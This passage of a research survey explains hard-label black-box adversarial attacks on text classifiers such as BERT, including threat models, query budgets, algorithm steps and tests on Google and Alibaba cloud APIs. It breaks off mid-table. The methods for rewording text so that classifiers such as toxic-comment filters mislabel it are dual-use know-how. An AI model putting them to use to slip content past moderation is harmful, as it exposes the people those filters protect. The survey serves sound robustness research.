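# Hard-label black-box attacks on text classifiers as a simulation of commercial APIs

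## What a hard-label attacker sees, and why researchers assume it

A text classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Online shops use text classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative, email providers to catch spam, and social networks to find toxic comments, meaning abusive or harassing ones. A company that does not want to build a classifier can rent one through an application programming interface (API). The company's software sends a text to the provider over the internet and receives a result. Each exchange is called a query.

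Someone can alter a text so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still understand it the same way. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the classifier under attack the victim model. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which changing one word is enough. A film review complained that a certain Davis was so "enamored" of her own creation that she could not see how insufferable the character was. A classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, labelled the sentence negative. When "enamored" was replaced with "enthralled", it labelled the sentence positive.

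Human judgment is part of the definition of an adversarial example. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires that people still put the altered text in its original class, that it mean the same as the original, and that it read naturally. Without such requirements, a changed label would not show that the classifier had made a mistake, because an attacker could replace a positive review with a negative one and the classifier would be right to label it negative.

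A hard-label attack searches for adversarial examples using only the label that the classifier returns for each query. Researchers usually justify this restriction by saying that commercial APIs impose it.

### Three levels of access

How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Security researchers describe the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge, access and costs in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the text completely, or break into the provider's computers and change the model.

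Work on text attacks distinguishes three levels of access:

- **White-box access.** The attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if a part of the input changed slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to choose which character of a text to swap for another.
- **Score-based access**, also called soft-label access. The attacker can only send texts and read the output, but each label comes with a confidence score, typically a number between 0 and 1.
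- **Hard-label access**, also called decision-based access. The attacker can only send texts and read the output, and the output is the label alone.

Score-based and hard-label access are both forms of black-box access, in which the attacker cannot look inside the model.

### The task in symbols

Write the original text as a sequence of words, x = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), and the victim model as a function f that returns a label. The classifier gets the original right. The attacker has a set of synonyms for each word and builds a new text x′ by replacing some of the words. Liu and colleagues look for the best such text, which they define as follows:

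$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} \ \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Of all the altered texts that change the label, the attacker wants the one closest in meaning to the original. Sim is the semantic similarity, an automatic score from a sentence encoder, which is a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The score measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. Researchers also report the perturbation rate, the share of words that the attacker changed. Changing two words in a twenty-word review gives a rate of 10 percent.

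Other papers vary the objective. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) minimises the perturbation rate instead of maximising similarity, and *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) accepts any text above a minimum similarity. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the number of queries used on x′ not exceed a fixed query budget η.

Any wrong label satisfies the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x), but in practice an attacker may care about only one direction of error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless ones flagged as malicious.

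The attacker can compute Sim on their own computer as often as they like, but they have to query the classifier to find out whether a text changes the label. With 50 options for each of ten replaceable words, there are nearly 10¹⁷ possible texts. No query budget covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so each answer has to help the attacker choose the next query, which is harder without scores.

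### A toy example

In an invented example, a classifier calls a review positive when the review scores above 0.5. This cut-off is the decision threshold, the score above which a system's operator treats a text as belonging to a class. The attacker sends a short review, then sends it again with one word deleted.

| Text sent | Score for "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A delightful story about the sea | 0.94 | positive |
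| A story about the sea | 0.71 | positive |
| A delightful story about sea | 0.94 | positive |

A score-based attacker reads the middle column. Deleting "delightful" lowers the score by 0.23 and deleting "the" doesn't change it, so the attacker targets "delightful". Jin and colleagues rank words this way. If deleting a word doesn't change the label, the word's importance is the classifier's score for the original class before the deletion minus its score for that class afterward. The attacker then tries synonyms for the most important word. Even a synonym that doesn't change the label is useful, because the attacker can see how far it moved the score.

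A hard-label attacker sees only the last column, which gives the same answer all three times and so doesn't distinguish "delightful" from "the". A change that lowers the score to 0.51 looks the same as one that does nothing. With two classes, each answer carries at most one bit of information, and an answer the attacker could have predicted carries almost none. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that deleting one word from a text seldom changes its label, so the method that score-based attackers use to rank words is useless here.

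The label becomes informative close to the threshold. Suppose the attacker has already changed several words, including "delightful" and "the", and the text now scores 0.48, which makes it negative. Putting "delightful" back lifts the score above 0.5 and returns the label to positive, while putting "the" back leaves it negative, so the labels alone show which word matters. Yu and colleagues base their attack on the fact that labels change often around an adversarial text but rarely around an original one.

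Researchers first studied this problem with images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the boundary attack, which starts from an image the classifier already mislabels and moves it step by step toward the original while keeping it mislabeled. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) added limits on queries, and its results suggest how much scores help an attacker. To make one image classifier output a chosen wrong class, the median attack took 11,550 queries with the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone.

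### The argument from realism

Researchers usually justify limiting the attacker to labels by saying that real attackers have no choice. The idea is older than the text attacks. In 2016, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* described an attacker who could only observe the labels that a remote model gave to chosen inputs. Papernot and colleagues used those labels to train a substitute model, built adversarial examples against it, and sent them to models hosted by three companies. MetaMind's model misclassified 84 percent of them, Amazon's 96 percent and Google's 89 percent.

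Papers on text attacks tend to compress the argument into two or three sentences. Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, write that companies deploy neural networks through APIs and that users therefore have no access to "both parameter gradients and probability distributions of all categories". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The provider keeps the inside of the model hidden.
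2. The attacker can send the model texts of their own choosing and read the answers.
3. Each answer is a label and nothing more.
4. The attacker can send only a limited number of queries.

If all four claims hold, the attacker is in the position that the formal task describes. But some could hold for a given service while others do not.

The oldest premise is that providers hide their models, which is why researchers moved from white-box to black-box attacks. Liu and colleagues call white-box attacks on text "excessively idealistic" because most developers will not release their models and data.

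The premise that the attacker can query the model gets the least discussion. Papers usually leave it implicit in the word "API", though Brendel and colleagues do state that their attacker can observe the model's final decision "for arbitrary inputs". For this to hold, the attacker must be free to submit any text, including clumsy, half-finished text, and must be able to tell which answer belongs to which text. The answers must also come back quickly enough to guide the next query, since every attack of this kind works by repeatedly guessing and checking. The premise does not fit an invisible system, meaning a deployed machine-learning system whose output outsiders see late, indirectly or not at all.

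A hard-label attacker, unlike a score-based one, sees no confidence scores. Papers differ in how broadly they claim that real systems hide these scores. Liu and colleagues write that "most real APIs do not allow users to access the confidence scores", and Guo and colleagues repeat this in 2026 in nearly the same words. Saxena's claim is narrower. He grants that the language APIs of Google, Amazon and Microsoft return scores, but notes that users of a finished product, such as a social platform's filter for toxic comments, don't see them. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example for images, the Google Photos app, which labels a user's pictures without showing scores. Saxena adds that a provider could easily hide the scores to make attacks harder. A survey of what APIs return would test the claim by Liu and colleagues, but not Saxena's claim about finished products.

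As for the limit on queries, researchers give several reasons for it:

- **Money.** Ilyas and colleagues cite the 2018 price list of Clarifai, an image-recognition company, which charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. An attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.
- **Rules set by the provider.** Ye and colleagues write that operators usually restrict queries "to defend against malicious attacks". Zhu and colleagues point to call limits at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. They allow their attack 100 queries per text, and they defend that figure with the limit on Hugging Face's free service, typically 200 calls a minute.
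- **Exposure.** Guo and colleagues add that a large number of similar inputs raises the risk that someone will notice the attacker.

Price limits how many queries an attacker can afford, a rate limit restricts how fast they can send them, and fear of exposure limits how many near-identical texts they send from one source. The formal task replaces all three limits with a single maximum number of queries per attacked text.

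The papers conclude from these premises that a hard-label attack with few queries reproduces an attacker's actual situation. Zhu and colleagues write, "In reality, the adversarial examples attack setting is hard-label with tiny model queries." Liu and colleagues write that black-box attacks better simulate the conditions "under which an actual attacker might operate", and so lead to a more accurate evaluation of a model's robustness. This reasoning is still current in 2026, and it extends beyond text. The attacker in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) makes small numerical changes to an input, but also works through something like an online API and gets only the top label. In *PivotAttack* (2026), Liang, Xiao and colleagues call the hard-label setting "the most restrictive and realistic scenario".

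The hard-label setting is the most restrictive of the three by definition, but whether it is realistic depends on how providers and attackers behave. One argument for hard-label attacks relies only on the setting being the most restrictive.

### The argument that needs no realism

An attacker who receives scores or has the model's parameters can use only the label, so they can do anything a hard-label attacker can. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe what a black-box attacker can do as only a subset of what a white-box attacker can do.

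If a hard-label attacker finds a text that keeps its meaning but changes the label, the same text would work for an attacker with more information, because the weakness is in the model. The success rate of a hard-label attack is therefore a lower bound on what the best score-based or white-box attacker could achieve with at least as many queries and the same permitted changes to the text. This holds regardless of how commercial APIs work.

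A classifier that resists a hard-label attacker may still be vulnerable to a score-based one. If the hard-label attacker in the toy example gives up after a hundred answers of "positive", a score-based attacker may still succeed, because a handful of queries can reveal that "delightful" is the word to replace. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness in a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". A developer who wants assurance against all three kinds of attacker should therefore test against the white-box attacker, who knows the most.

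A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, even against hard-label attackers, because it tests only one algorithm with one budget. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that a stronger attack might have found the adversarial example that a weaker one missed. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that the robustness an attack measures is an upper bound on worst-case robustness. Athalye and colleagues observe that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

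Djilani and colleagues (2024), in *RobustBlack*, show that such results depend heavily on the choice of victim model. They ran 13 popular black-box attacks against image classifiers with up-to-date defences and found that even the most advanced attacks struggled against models with simple adversarial training, in which developers include adversarial examples in the training data. Models hardened against strong white-box attacks also held up better against black-box ones, which is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' rule.

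This argument ranks attackers by what they could do, which does not always match how published algorithms perform. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, a score-based attack called PSO succeeded on 60.3 percent of long film reviews against a BERT classifier, while their own hard-label attack succeeded on 81.5 percent with the same number of queries. PSO did worse because its search was less efficient, and an attacker with access to scores could have ignored the scores and run the better algorithm.

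Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leave the model as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a warning sign of this, because a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack. They examined nine defences that had claimed white-box robustness at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on useless gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Brendel and colleagues had already used their boundary attack to break defensive distillation, an earlier defence that masks gradients. An attack that uses only labels needs no gradients, so it can expose the weakness of such defences whether or not any real service withholds its scores.

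## The first hard-label attacks on text and the query budget

Later papers on hard-label attacks often refer to three attacks published in 2020 and 2022. Each takes a different approach to the problem in the toy example, where the classifier returns "positive" whatever the attacker tries.

Label-only attacks on text classifiers date back to at least 2018. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes one from that year that turns a sentence into a vector, adds noise, turns the vector back into a sentence and repeats this until the label changes. That attack rewrites whole sentences, and Zang and colleagues knew of no label-only attack that replaced individual words. Saxena believed that TextDecepter, posted in August 2020, was the first attack on a text classifier to use labels alone. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) made much the same claim for their own attack that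 December, in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. The three attacks described here all replace words.

### TextDecepter

Saxena's attack queries the classifier with pieces of the text. Even when no single change alters the label of a long film review, the review contains strong and weak sentences, which the attacker can send separately. For a review that the classifier labels negative, the attack has four steps.

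1. The attacker sends every sentence on its own and sorts the sentences by label. They join the positive ones into a single text and add negative sentences to it, first one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups. A sentence that turns the joined text negative by itself ranks highest. A sentence that needs one partner to do so ranks next.
2. Within the important sentences, the attacker ranks words by part of speech, with adjectives ahead of adverbs, and nouns and pronouns further down. This costs no queries.
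3. The attacker tries synonyms for each word in turn. If a synonym changes the label of the whole review, the search is over. Otherwise the attacker keeps a synonym that changes the label of its sentence alone or, failing that, one that changes the label of a mixture from step 1.
4. Once the whole review has a new label, the attacker restores every replaced word that the new label does not depend on.

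Mixtures of positive and negative sentences tend to lie closer to the threshold than the full review does, so changing one word in a mixture can change its label and give the attacker information. Saxena assumes that the sentences' contributions add up, which is only roughly true of a neural network, but using mixtures clearly helps. With them, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 88.3 to 30.9 percent, compared with 63.2 percent when Saxena accepted only synonyms that changed the label of the full text.

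The trick can take many queries. In the worst case the attacker tries every combination of the negative sentences, and ten sentences have 1,023 combinations. Saxena tested the attack, with no limit on queries, on BERT and on two older and smaller kinds of neural network, WordCNN and WordLSTM. Against BERT, the attack used about 190 queries per review on MR, a collection of film reviews that average 20 words, and about 1,720 on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words.

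Saxena also ran TextDecepter on Google's live language service, where it lowered accuracy on short reviews from 76.4 to 16.6 percent with about 127 queries per review. Google's classifier labeled the review "strange and beautiful film" negative after TextDecepter replaced "beautiful" with "resplendent". Google returns confidence scores, but Saxena chose to ignore them, and his own comparison suggests that this made the attack less effective. TextBugger, an attack that uses the scores, succeeded on 86.9 percent of reviews and changed 3.8 percent of the words, while TextDecepter succeeded on 78 percent and changed more than 10 percent.

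TextDecepter relies heavily on the attacker being able to submit any text. Many of its queries are single sentences or odd combinations of sentences that no reviewer would post. A cloud API accepts these, but on a social platform, where posting may be the only way to query the filter, the attacker would have to publish them.

### A genetic algorithm

Maheshwary and colleagues first change the text until the classifier mislabels it, then restore as much of the original as they can while keeping the wrong label. Later papers call the attack HLBB or HLGA.

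The attacker damages the text at random, picking 30 percent of the word positions and replacing the words there one after another, each with a random choice from the 50 nearest synonyms that share its part of speech. After each replacement, the attacker queries the classifier and stops as soon as the label changes. The resulting text usually reads poorly, but the classifier now mislabels it, and on this side of the threshold single words do affect the label.

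The attacker begins the repair by undoing unnecessary changes. The attacker puts each original word back on its own, then ranks the restorations that leave the label wrong by how much similarity to the original text each one recovers. The attacker then restores words in that order, stopping just before the label would become correct again.

The rest of the attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The attack keeps a population of up to 30 altered texts and breeds better ones from them.

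- *Mutation* works on one replaced word of one candidate. The attacker tries the original word first. If that would correct the label, they try all the synonyms and keep the one that gives the highest similarity while the label stays wrong.
- *Selection* picks two parents, with a chance proportional to the exponential of their similarity to the original text. The preference is mild. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is about 11 percent likelier to be picked than one with 0.8.
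- *Crossover* builds a new text by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random. The attacker discards offspring that the classifier labels correctly.

The cycle repeats up to 100 times, always carrying the best text so far into the next round. The algorithm improves the similarity score and uses the classifier's answers only as a filter.

Maheshwary and colleagues tested their genetic attack on 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. Five are classification datasets, covering short film reviews, long film reviews from IMDB, Yelp reviews, news topics and the topics of Yahoo Answers questions. The other two are for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the short film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86 to 7.4 percent and changed 10.7 percent of the words. TextFooler,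 the score-based attack of Jin and colleagues, cut accuracy to 11.5 percent and changed 16.7 percent of the words. On IMDB, the genetic attack left BERT at 1.1 percent accuracy with 3.1 percent of the words changed, while TextFooler left it at 13.6 percent with 6.1 percent changed.

As with PSO, the score-based attack probably lost because the genetic attack searched better. It is hard to say how much more the genetic attack searched, because Maheshwary and colleagues report accuracy, changed words and grammatical errors but no query counts. By their description, one mutation takes up to 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms. A round with 29 new candidates takes up to 1,479 queries for mutation alone, and the settings allow 100 rounds.

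Much of the improvement happens before the genetic algorithm starts. On IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1 percent of the words, and the similarity to the original text was 0.60. Undoing unnecessary changes reduced the share of changed words to 6.0 percent and raised the similarity to 0.80. The genetic algorithm then brought these figures to 3.1 percent and 0.89.

### TextHoaxer

Ye and colleagues object that the genetic attack makes an "ideal assumption that the victim model does not restrict the number of queries". They argue that using a population wastes queries because the attacker has to run the same kind of test on every member. TextHoaxer keeps the random start but works on a single candidate.

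To improve a candidate without trying every synonym, the attacker needs some idea of which direction is better. Ye and colleagues get this from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The attacker adds a shift pᵢ to eᵢ, the vector of the i-th original word, and picks the synonym whose vector lies nearest to eᵢ + pᵢ. If the shift is small enough, the nearest word is the original, so the word stays the same. The shifts for all the words form a matrix P, so the attacker can choose words by adjusting the numbers in P.

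Each shift has a length γᵢ and a direction ρᵢ, so that pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ. The attacker looks for the matrix that makes the following loss as small as possible while the label stays wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_3 \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\gamma_i|$$

The similarity term rewards an altered text x′ whose overall meaning is close to that of the original x. The sum of squared lengths, which Ye and colleagues call the pair-wise perturbation constraint, compares the texts word by word. Squaring the lengths gives the heaviest penalty to substitutes far from the words they replace. The sum of unsquared lengths is a sparsity constraint, which favours keeping most shifts at or near zero so that most of the original words stay. Ye and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.1, which makes overall similarity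 the main goal.

A white-box attacker could use the model's gradients to decide how to change P. TextHoaxer estimates a direction from trial steps instead:

1. The attacker draws a random direction uᵢ for every word and computes trial shifts vᵢ = pᵢ + βuᵢ, where β sets the size of the step.
2. Starting from the original text, the attacker replaces words according to the trial shifts, longest shift first, and queries the classifier until the label changes. This gives a neighbouring adversarial text v′.
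3. The attacker compares the neighbour's similarity to the original with that of the current text and computes

$$g_i = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Sim}(x, v') - \mathrm{Sim}(x, x')}{\beta}\; u_i$$

4. The attacker updates each shift by the rule pᵢ ← pᵢ − η(gᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ), where η is the learning rate.

If the current text has a similarity of 0.70 and the neighbour has 0.74, the published settings of β = 0.5 and η = 0.3 give gᵢ = −0.08uᵢ, and the shift moves by 0.024uᵢ toward the neighbour. If the neighbour had 0.66 instead, the shift would move the same distance the other way. The term 2λ₂pᵢ, from the pair-wise constraint, shrinks every shift by 6 percent per step, which pulls each word back toward the original.

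The attacker then holds the directions fixed and adjusts the lengths. They estimate how much a word affects similarity by deleting it from the altered text and recomputing the score. The attack alternates between the two kinds of update and returns the most similar adversarial text it finds.

The estimate, which Ye and colleagues call a gradient, describes changes in similarity rather than in the classifier's confidence. The attack uses the labels only in step 2, where they determine how many words the attacker has to replace. Using one random direction per step also makes the estimate noisy. Liu and colleagues later complained that TextHoaxer wastes queries because its gradients are inaccurate.

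### How much better the later attack is

Ye and colleagues used the same 1,000 test texts per dataset as Maheshwary and colleagues and allowed 1,000 queries per text. They compared TextHoaxer with the genetic attack and with four score-based attacks. These are some of the results against BERT:

| Attack | Similarity, short film reviews | Words changed | Similarity, IMDB | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
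| TextFooler, labels only | 56.7% | 16.3% | 82.2% | 5.8% |
| TextBugger, labels only | 61.7% | 15.1% | 82.9% | 5.7% |
| Genetic attack (HLBB) | 62.5% | 14.5% | 83.2% | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 67.3% | 11.9% | 84.7% | 5.2% |

The table has no column for success rate because every attack began from the same random start, which determines whether the label changes. BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was therefore 1 percent under every attack. The attacks used their remaining queries to make the text more similar to the original.

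In a 20-word review, the difference between 14.5 and 11.9 percent is about half a word. Ye and colleagues asked human judges to rank the outputs of all six attacks by similarity to the original for 20 texts. TextHoaxer and the genetic attack tied with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst of the six averaged 3.67. With 20 texts and standard deviations of about 1.5, these rankings can't separate the methods or show that the gain in automatic similarity matters to readers.

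Yu and colleagues reran both attacks under different rules. They allowed 2,000 queries, offered four synonyms per word instead of 50, and counted a success only if the attack changed less than a quarter of the words. Against BERT on short reviews, the genetic attack succeeded on 65.8 percent of texts and TextHoaxer on 67.1 percent. On news topics, the genetic attack succeeded on 54.7 percent and TextHoaxer on 52.0 percent. Which attack does better evidently depends on the set-up, and so does BERT's apparent weakness. BERT got almost every attacked text wrong in one laboratory's tests, but resisted about a third of the attacks on the same kind of review in the other's.

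The score-based attacks in the table were at a disadvantage because TextFooler and TextBugger need scores to choose words and synonyms, and Ye and colleagues gave them only labels. They acknowledge that such methods then have trouble telling synonyms apart. Zang and colleagues similarly adapted two score-based attacks to use only a signal of success or failure. This is a reasonable way to test whether old methods still work without scores, but it does not show how an attacker with scores would have done. The table therefore cannot support a claim that TextHoaxer is stronger than score-based attacks in general. Even without scores, TextBugger came within a point of the genetic attack on both sets of reviews.

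### A local model with its scores hidden

Apart from Saxena's run on Google's service, the attacks so far targeted models on the researchers' own machines. To use *hard-label-attack*, Maheshwary's public code for the genetic attack, users download trained BERT, LSTM and CNN models and give the program the model's path on their disk. The software library TextAttack also includes the attack, and one command runs it against a BERT model trained on film reviews.

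A text classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. To simulate an API, researchers write an attack that reads only the chosen class and ignores the scores, even though the scores are available on the same computer. Ilyas and colleagues described this practice in their work on images: "we restrict our access to the classifier according to the threat model".

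Hiding the scores is a sound way to find out what an algorithm can achieve with labels alone. For that purpose it makes no difference whether the model sits in a data centre or under a desk. But the researcher has assumed that services return only labels, and the experiment can't test that assumption. Several other features of a commercial service are also missing:

- A local model answers every query immediately and free of charge, and nobody watches for suspicious traffic. The query budget is a counter that stops the program.
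- The budget covers only the final attack. Maheshwary and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset to tune their algorithm's settings. Someone attacking a live service would have to pay for queries like these as well, or tune on a different model and hope that the settings carry over.
- The local models trained on text from the same collections as the texts under attack, and they are much more accurate on it than commercial services are. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, a language model called ALBERT classified 94.5 percent of short film-review sentences correctly, while Microsoft's service managed 71.6 percent and that of a company called MeaningCloud 72.8 percent.

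An attacker could prepare adversarial texts on a local model if those texts also fooled other models. Maheshwary and colleagues tested this. IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT fooled other models only occasionally: the WordCNN still classified 85 percent of them correctly and the WordLSTM 87 percent. Transfer was much better on pairs of short sentences, where accuracy fell to 53 percent for one model and 38.5 percent for another. For long reviews, then, the results show that the search method can find adversarial texts for a model of this kind, but an attacker would have to repeat the search against the actual target.

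### Where the 1,000 queries come from

Neither Saxena nor Maheshwary and colleagues limited the number of queries. The attack by Zang and colleagues, from September 2020, is the earliest text attack discussed here to use a cap of 1,000. They were responding to a score-based attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average per adversarial example, which they considered impractical. Their attack trains against a BERT model that returns scores, then applies what it has learned to a model that returns only labels. In the label-only tests on local models, it averaged between 28 and 70 queries per text.

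Zang and colleagues don't explain why they chose 1,000, but they do explain why they lowered the cap to 300 for the two live services. A query to Microsoft's service took about a second, and 100 queries cost about 20 cents, so 1,000 queries would take 17 minutes and cost $2. A researcher with 1,000 test texts could therefore face a bill of $2,000 and more than 11 days of waiting, while an attacker who needs only one text to get through might be willing to pay $2. The lower cap thus reflects the time and money needed for an experiment at least as much as those needed for an attack, and prices and rate limits differ between providers.

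Ye and colleagues also set a limit of 1,000 queries for TextHoaxer. They call it "relatively tight" and cite neither a provider's terms nor an earlier paper for it. The attack of Zang and colleagues stops at the first text that changes the label, so their cap limits the search for any successful text. TextHoaxer usually has such a text after the random start and spends the rest of the budget bringing it closer to the original. If the attacker follows the 30 percent rule of Maheshwary and colleagues, the random start replaces at most six words in a 20-word review and so needs about six queries.

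Later papers copied this budget. Liu and colleagues write that they "exactly follow" Ye and colleagues in setting it, and they also used the same victim models, trained parameters and practice of testing 1,000 texts per dataset. Under these conditions, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 74.2 percent on short reviews against BERT, compared with 67.3 for TextHoaxer and 62.5 for the genetic attack. Keeping the conditions constant makes the three figures comparable, but it also means that an arbitrary choice from 2022 affects what counts as progress. Yu and colleagues instead allowed 2,000 queries for classification and 500 for inference, arguing that the tasks differ in difficulty.

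Ye and colleagues were right that their predecessors had left out a cost that real attackers face, and capping queries does hurt the genetic attack. The attack changed 3.1 percent of the words in IMDB reviews when Maheshwary and colleagues ran it without a query cap, and 5.6 percent when Ye and colleagues stopped it at 1,000 queries. Part of the gap may come from how each group counted, since Maheshwary and colleagues dropped texts with more than a quarter of their words changed. Still, one would expect a cap to hurt an algorithm that can use up 1,000 queries in a single round.

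Researchers can report an attack's query use without guessing the right budget. In their image experiments, Ilyas and colleagues set a very high query limit, recorded how many queries each attack needed, and published the distribution. A reader who knows a provider's prices can then work out what share of attacks would be affordable. Ye and colleagues partly took this approach by comparing TextHoaxer with the genetic attack at 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries on one dataset, and TextHoaxer led at every level.

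Later researchers have also criticized TextHoaxer and its successors. Guo and colleagues fault existing attacks for settling one word position at a time and never reconsidering it. Liang and colleagues object to starting with a heavily altered text and working back toward the original, a strategy they call "outside-in". Guo and colleagues still start from a randomly altered text, because doing so is fast and queries are limited.

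### Film reviews and news topics

The papers introduce their subject with spam, malware and abuse. Saxena motivates TextDecepter with toxic comments on social platforms, and Zang and colleagues open with phrases that evaded Google's toxic-comment detector. However, Saxena tests on film reviews instead, and Zang and colleagues test on film-review sentences, news topics and natural language inference.

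These datasets were practical to use because they are public, Jin and colleagues had released trained models for them, and everyone could attack the same 1,000 texts and compare results. But it is hard to say who would carry out most of these attacks. One of TextHoaxer's successes changes "What is 13 as a fraction?" to "What is 13 as a percentage?", which changes the classifier's label from science and mathematics to business and finance but doesn't obviously benefit anyone. It also changes the question's meaning, so it is doubtful even as an adversarial example. The genetic attack produced similar examples, including one that made BERT misjudge a pair of sentences by changing ski resorts to skating resorts, which are different places.

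Reviews come closer to a realistic case, because shops use sentiment scores to rank products and a seller might want to influence the ranking. However, the attacker must control the review's wording. Sellers do not write their customers' complaints, and customers who complain have little reason to want their reviews classified as positive. A seller who writes fake reviews can make them favourable without needing an attack.

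Someone who writes an abusive comment, by contrast, wants people to recognise the abuse and the classifier to miss it. Researchers disagree about whether the reworded comment also has to stay close to the original. The writer benefits only when the classifier labels abuse as harmless, but the film-review experiments count errors in both directions. A favourable review misclassified as unfavourable raises the success rate as much as the reverse.

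## An attack on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud

Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud both sell access to classifiers that label a text as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues tested both services with HQA-Attack, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Like the genetic attack and TextHoaxer, HQA-Attack starts from a randomly altered text and then makes it more like the original.

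### How HQA-Attack works

After the random start, the attacker repeats a loop with two stages.

The first stage restores original words. For each word that still differs, the attacker computes how similar the text would be to the original if that word were restored, which takes no queries. The attacker then queries the classifier with the restoration that increases similarity the most. If that restoration would return the text to its correct label, the attacker tries the next best one. After each successful restoration, the attacker recomputes all the similarities. The stage ends when no more words can be restored without correcting the label. With eight changed words, it takes between 8 and 36 queries.

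Earlier attacks ranked the words only once per round. Liu and colleagues argue that this ranking goes out of date because each restoration changes the text. To test this, they added their procedure to LeapAttack, a rival method. With WordCNN as the victim model, similarity rose from 63.2 to 65.3 percent on short film reviews and from 72.0 to 74.8 percent on news, but only from 74.3 to 74.6 percent on Yahoo questions.

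The second stage looks for better synonyms for the words that have to stay changed.

1. The attacker draws a random order in which to treat the words. Words whose replacements are close in meaning to the originals are somewhat likelier to come early.
2. For the first word, the attacker tries five random synonyms and queries the classifier about each. The transition word is the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong.
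3. The attacker picks five synonyms of the transition word and computes how similar the text would be with each of them. From these numbers the attacker estimates a direction in which similarity increases.
4. Starting from the transition word, the attacker chooses the synonym of the original word that lies most nearly in that direction and keeps the label wrong. Then the next word follows.

At the end of the stage, the attacker goes back to the original text and inserts the new words one by one until the label is wrong. Some of the new words may be unnecessary.

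The direction in step 3 is a weighted average. Write v̄ for the vector of the transition word and s̄ for the similarity of the text that contains it. Write vⱼ and sⱼ for the vector of the j-th sampled synonym and the similarity it would give. Then

$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j\,(v_j - \bar v), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_j - \bar s}{\sum_{l=1}^{5} |s_l - \bar s|}$$

For example, suppose only two synonyms are sampled, the transition word gives a similarity of 0.80, and the synonyms give 0.84 and 0.78. The differences are +0.04 and −0.02, so the weights are ⅔ and −⅓, and the direction points toward the first synonym and away from the second.

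Step 3 needs no queries. As Guo and colleagues describe, the transition word typically lets the attacker avoid querying the whole set of synonyms, but this doesn't hold in the worst case. In step 4 the attacker may have to try many synonyms before one keeps the label wrong, and Liu and colleagues allow for all 50 in their query analysis.

*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the returned labels to estimate a direction. The attacker first restores original words until the text is close to the threshold, then tries five synonyms in one position. A synonym scores +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if it becomes correct. The attacker subtracts the average of the five from each score and uses the results as weights. The direction therefore points toward words that keep the text mislabeled, and it substitutes for the confidence scores that the attacker cannot see. But if the classifier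 returns the same label for all five synonyms, every weight is zero and the queries produce no direction.

HQA-Attack's lead over LeapAttack depends on whose LeapAttack results are used. On short reviews with BERT as the victim model, Liu and colleagues report a similarity of 61.6 percent for LeapAttack with 1,000 queries, against 74.2 percent for HQA-Attack. Ye and colleagues had reported 68.0 percent for LeapAttack on the same dataset and victim model after only 750 queries. Using their figure reduces HQA-Attack's lead from 12.6 to 6.2 percentage points.

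### The live test

To test the two cloud services, Liu and colleagues selected 100 short reviews of films, each at least 20 words long. They compared three attacks and allowed each one 350 queries, evidently for each review, since 350 in total would have left fewer than four per review. They attribute the small scale to the "limited service budgets" of Google and Alibaba.

| Attack | Google: similarity | Google: words changed | Alibaba: similarity | Alibaba: words changed |
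|---|---|---|---|---|
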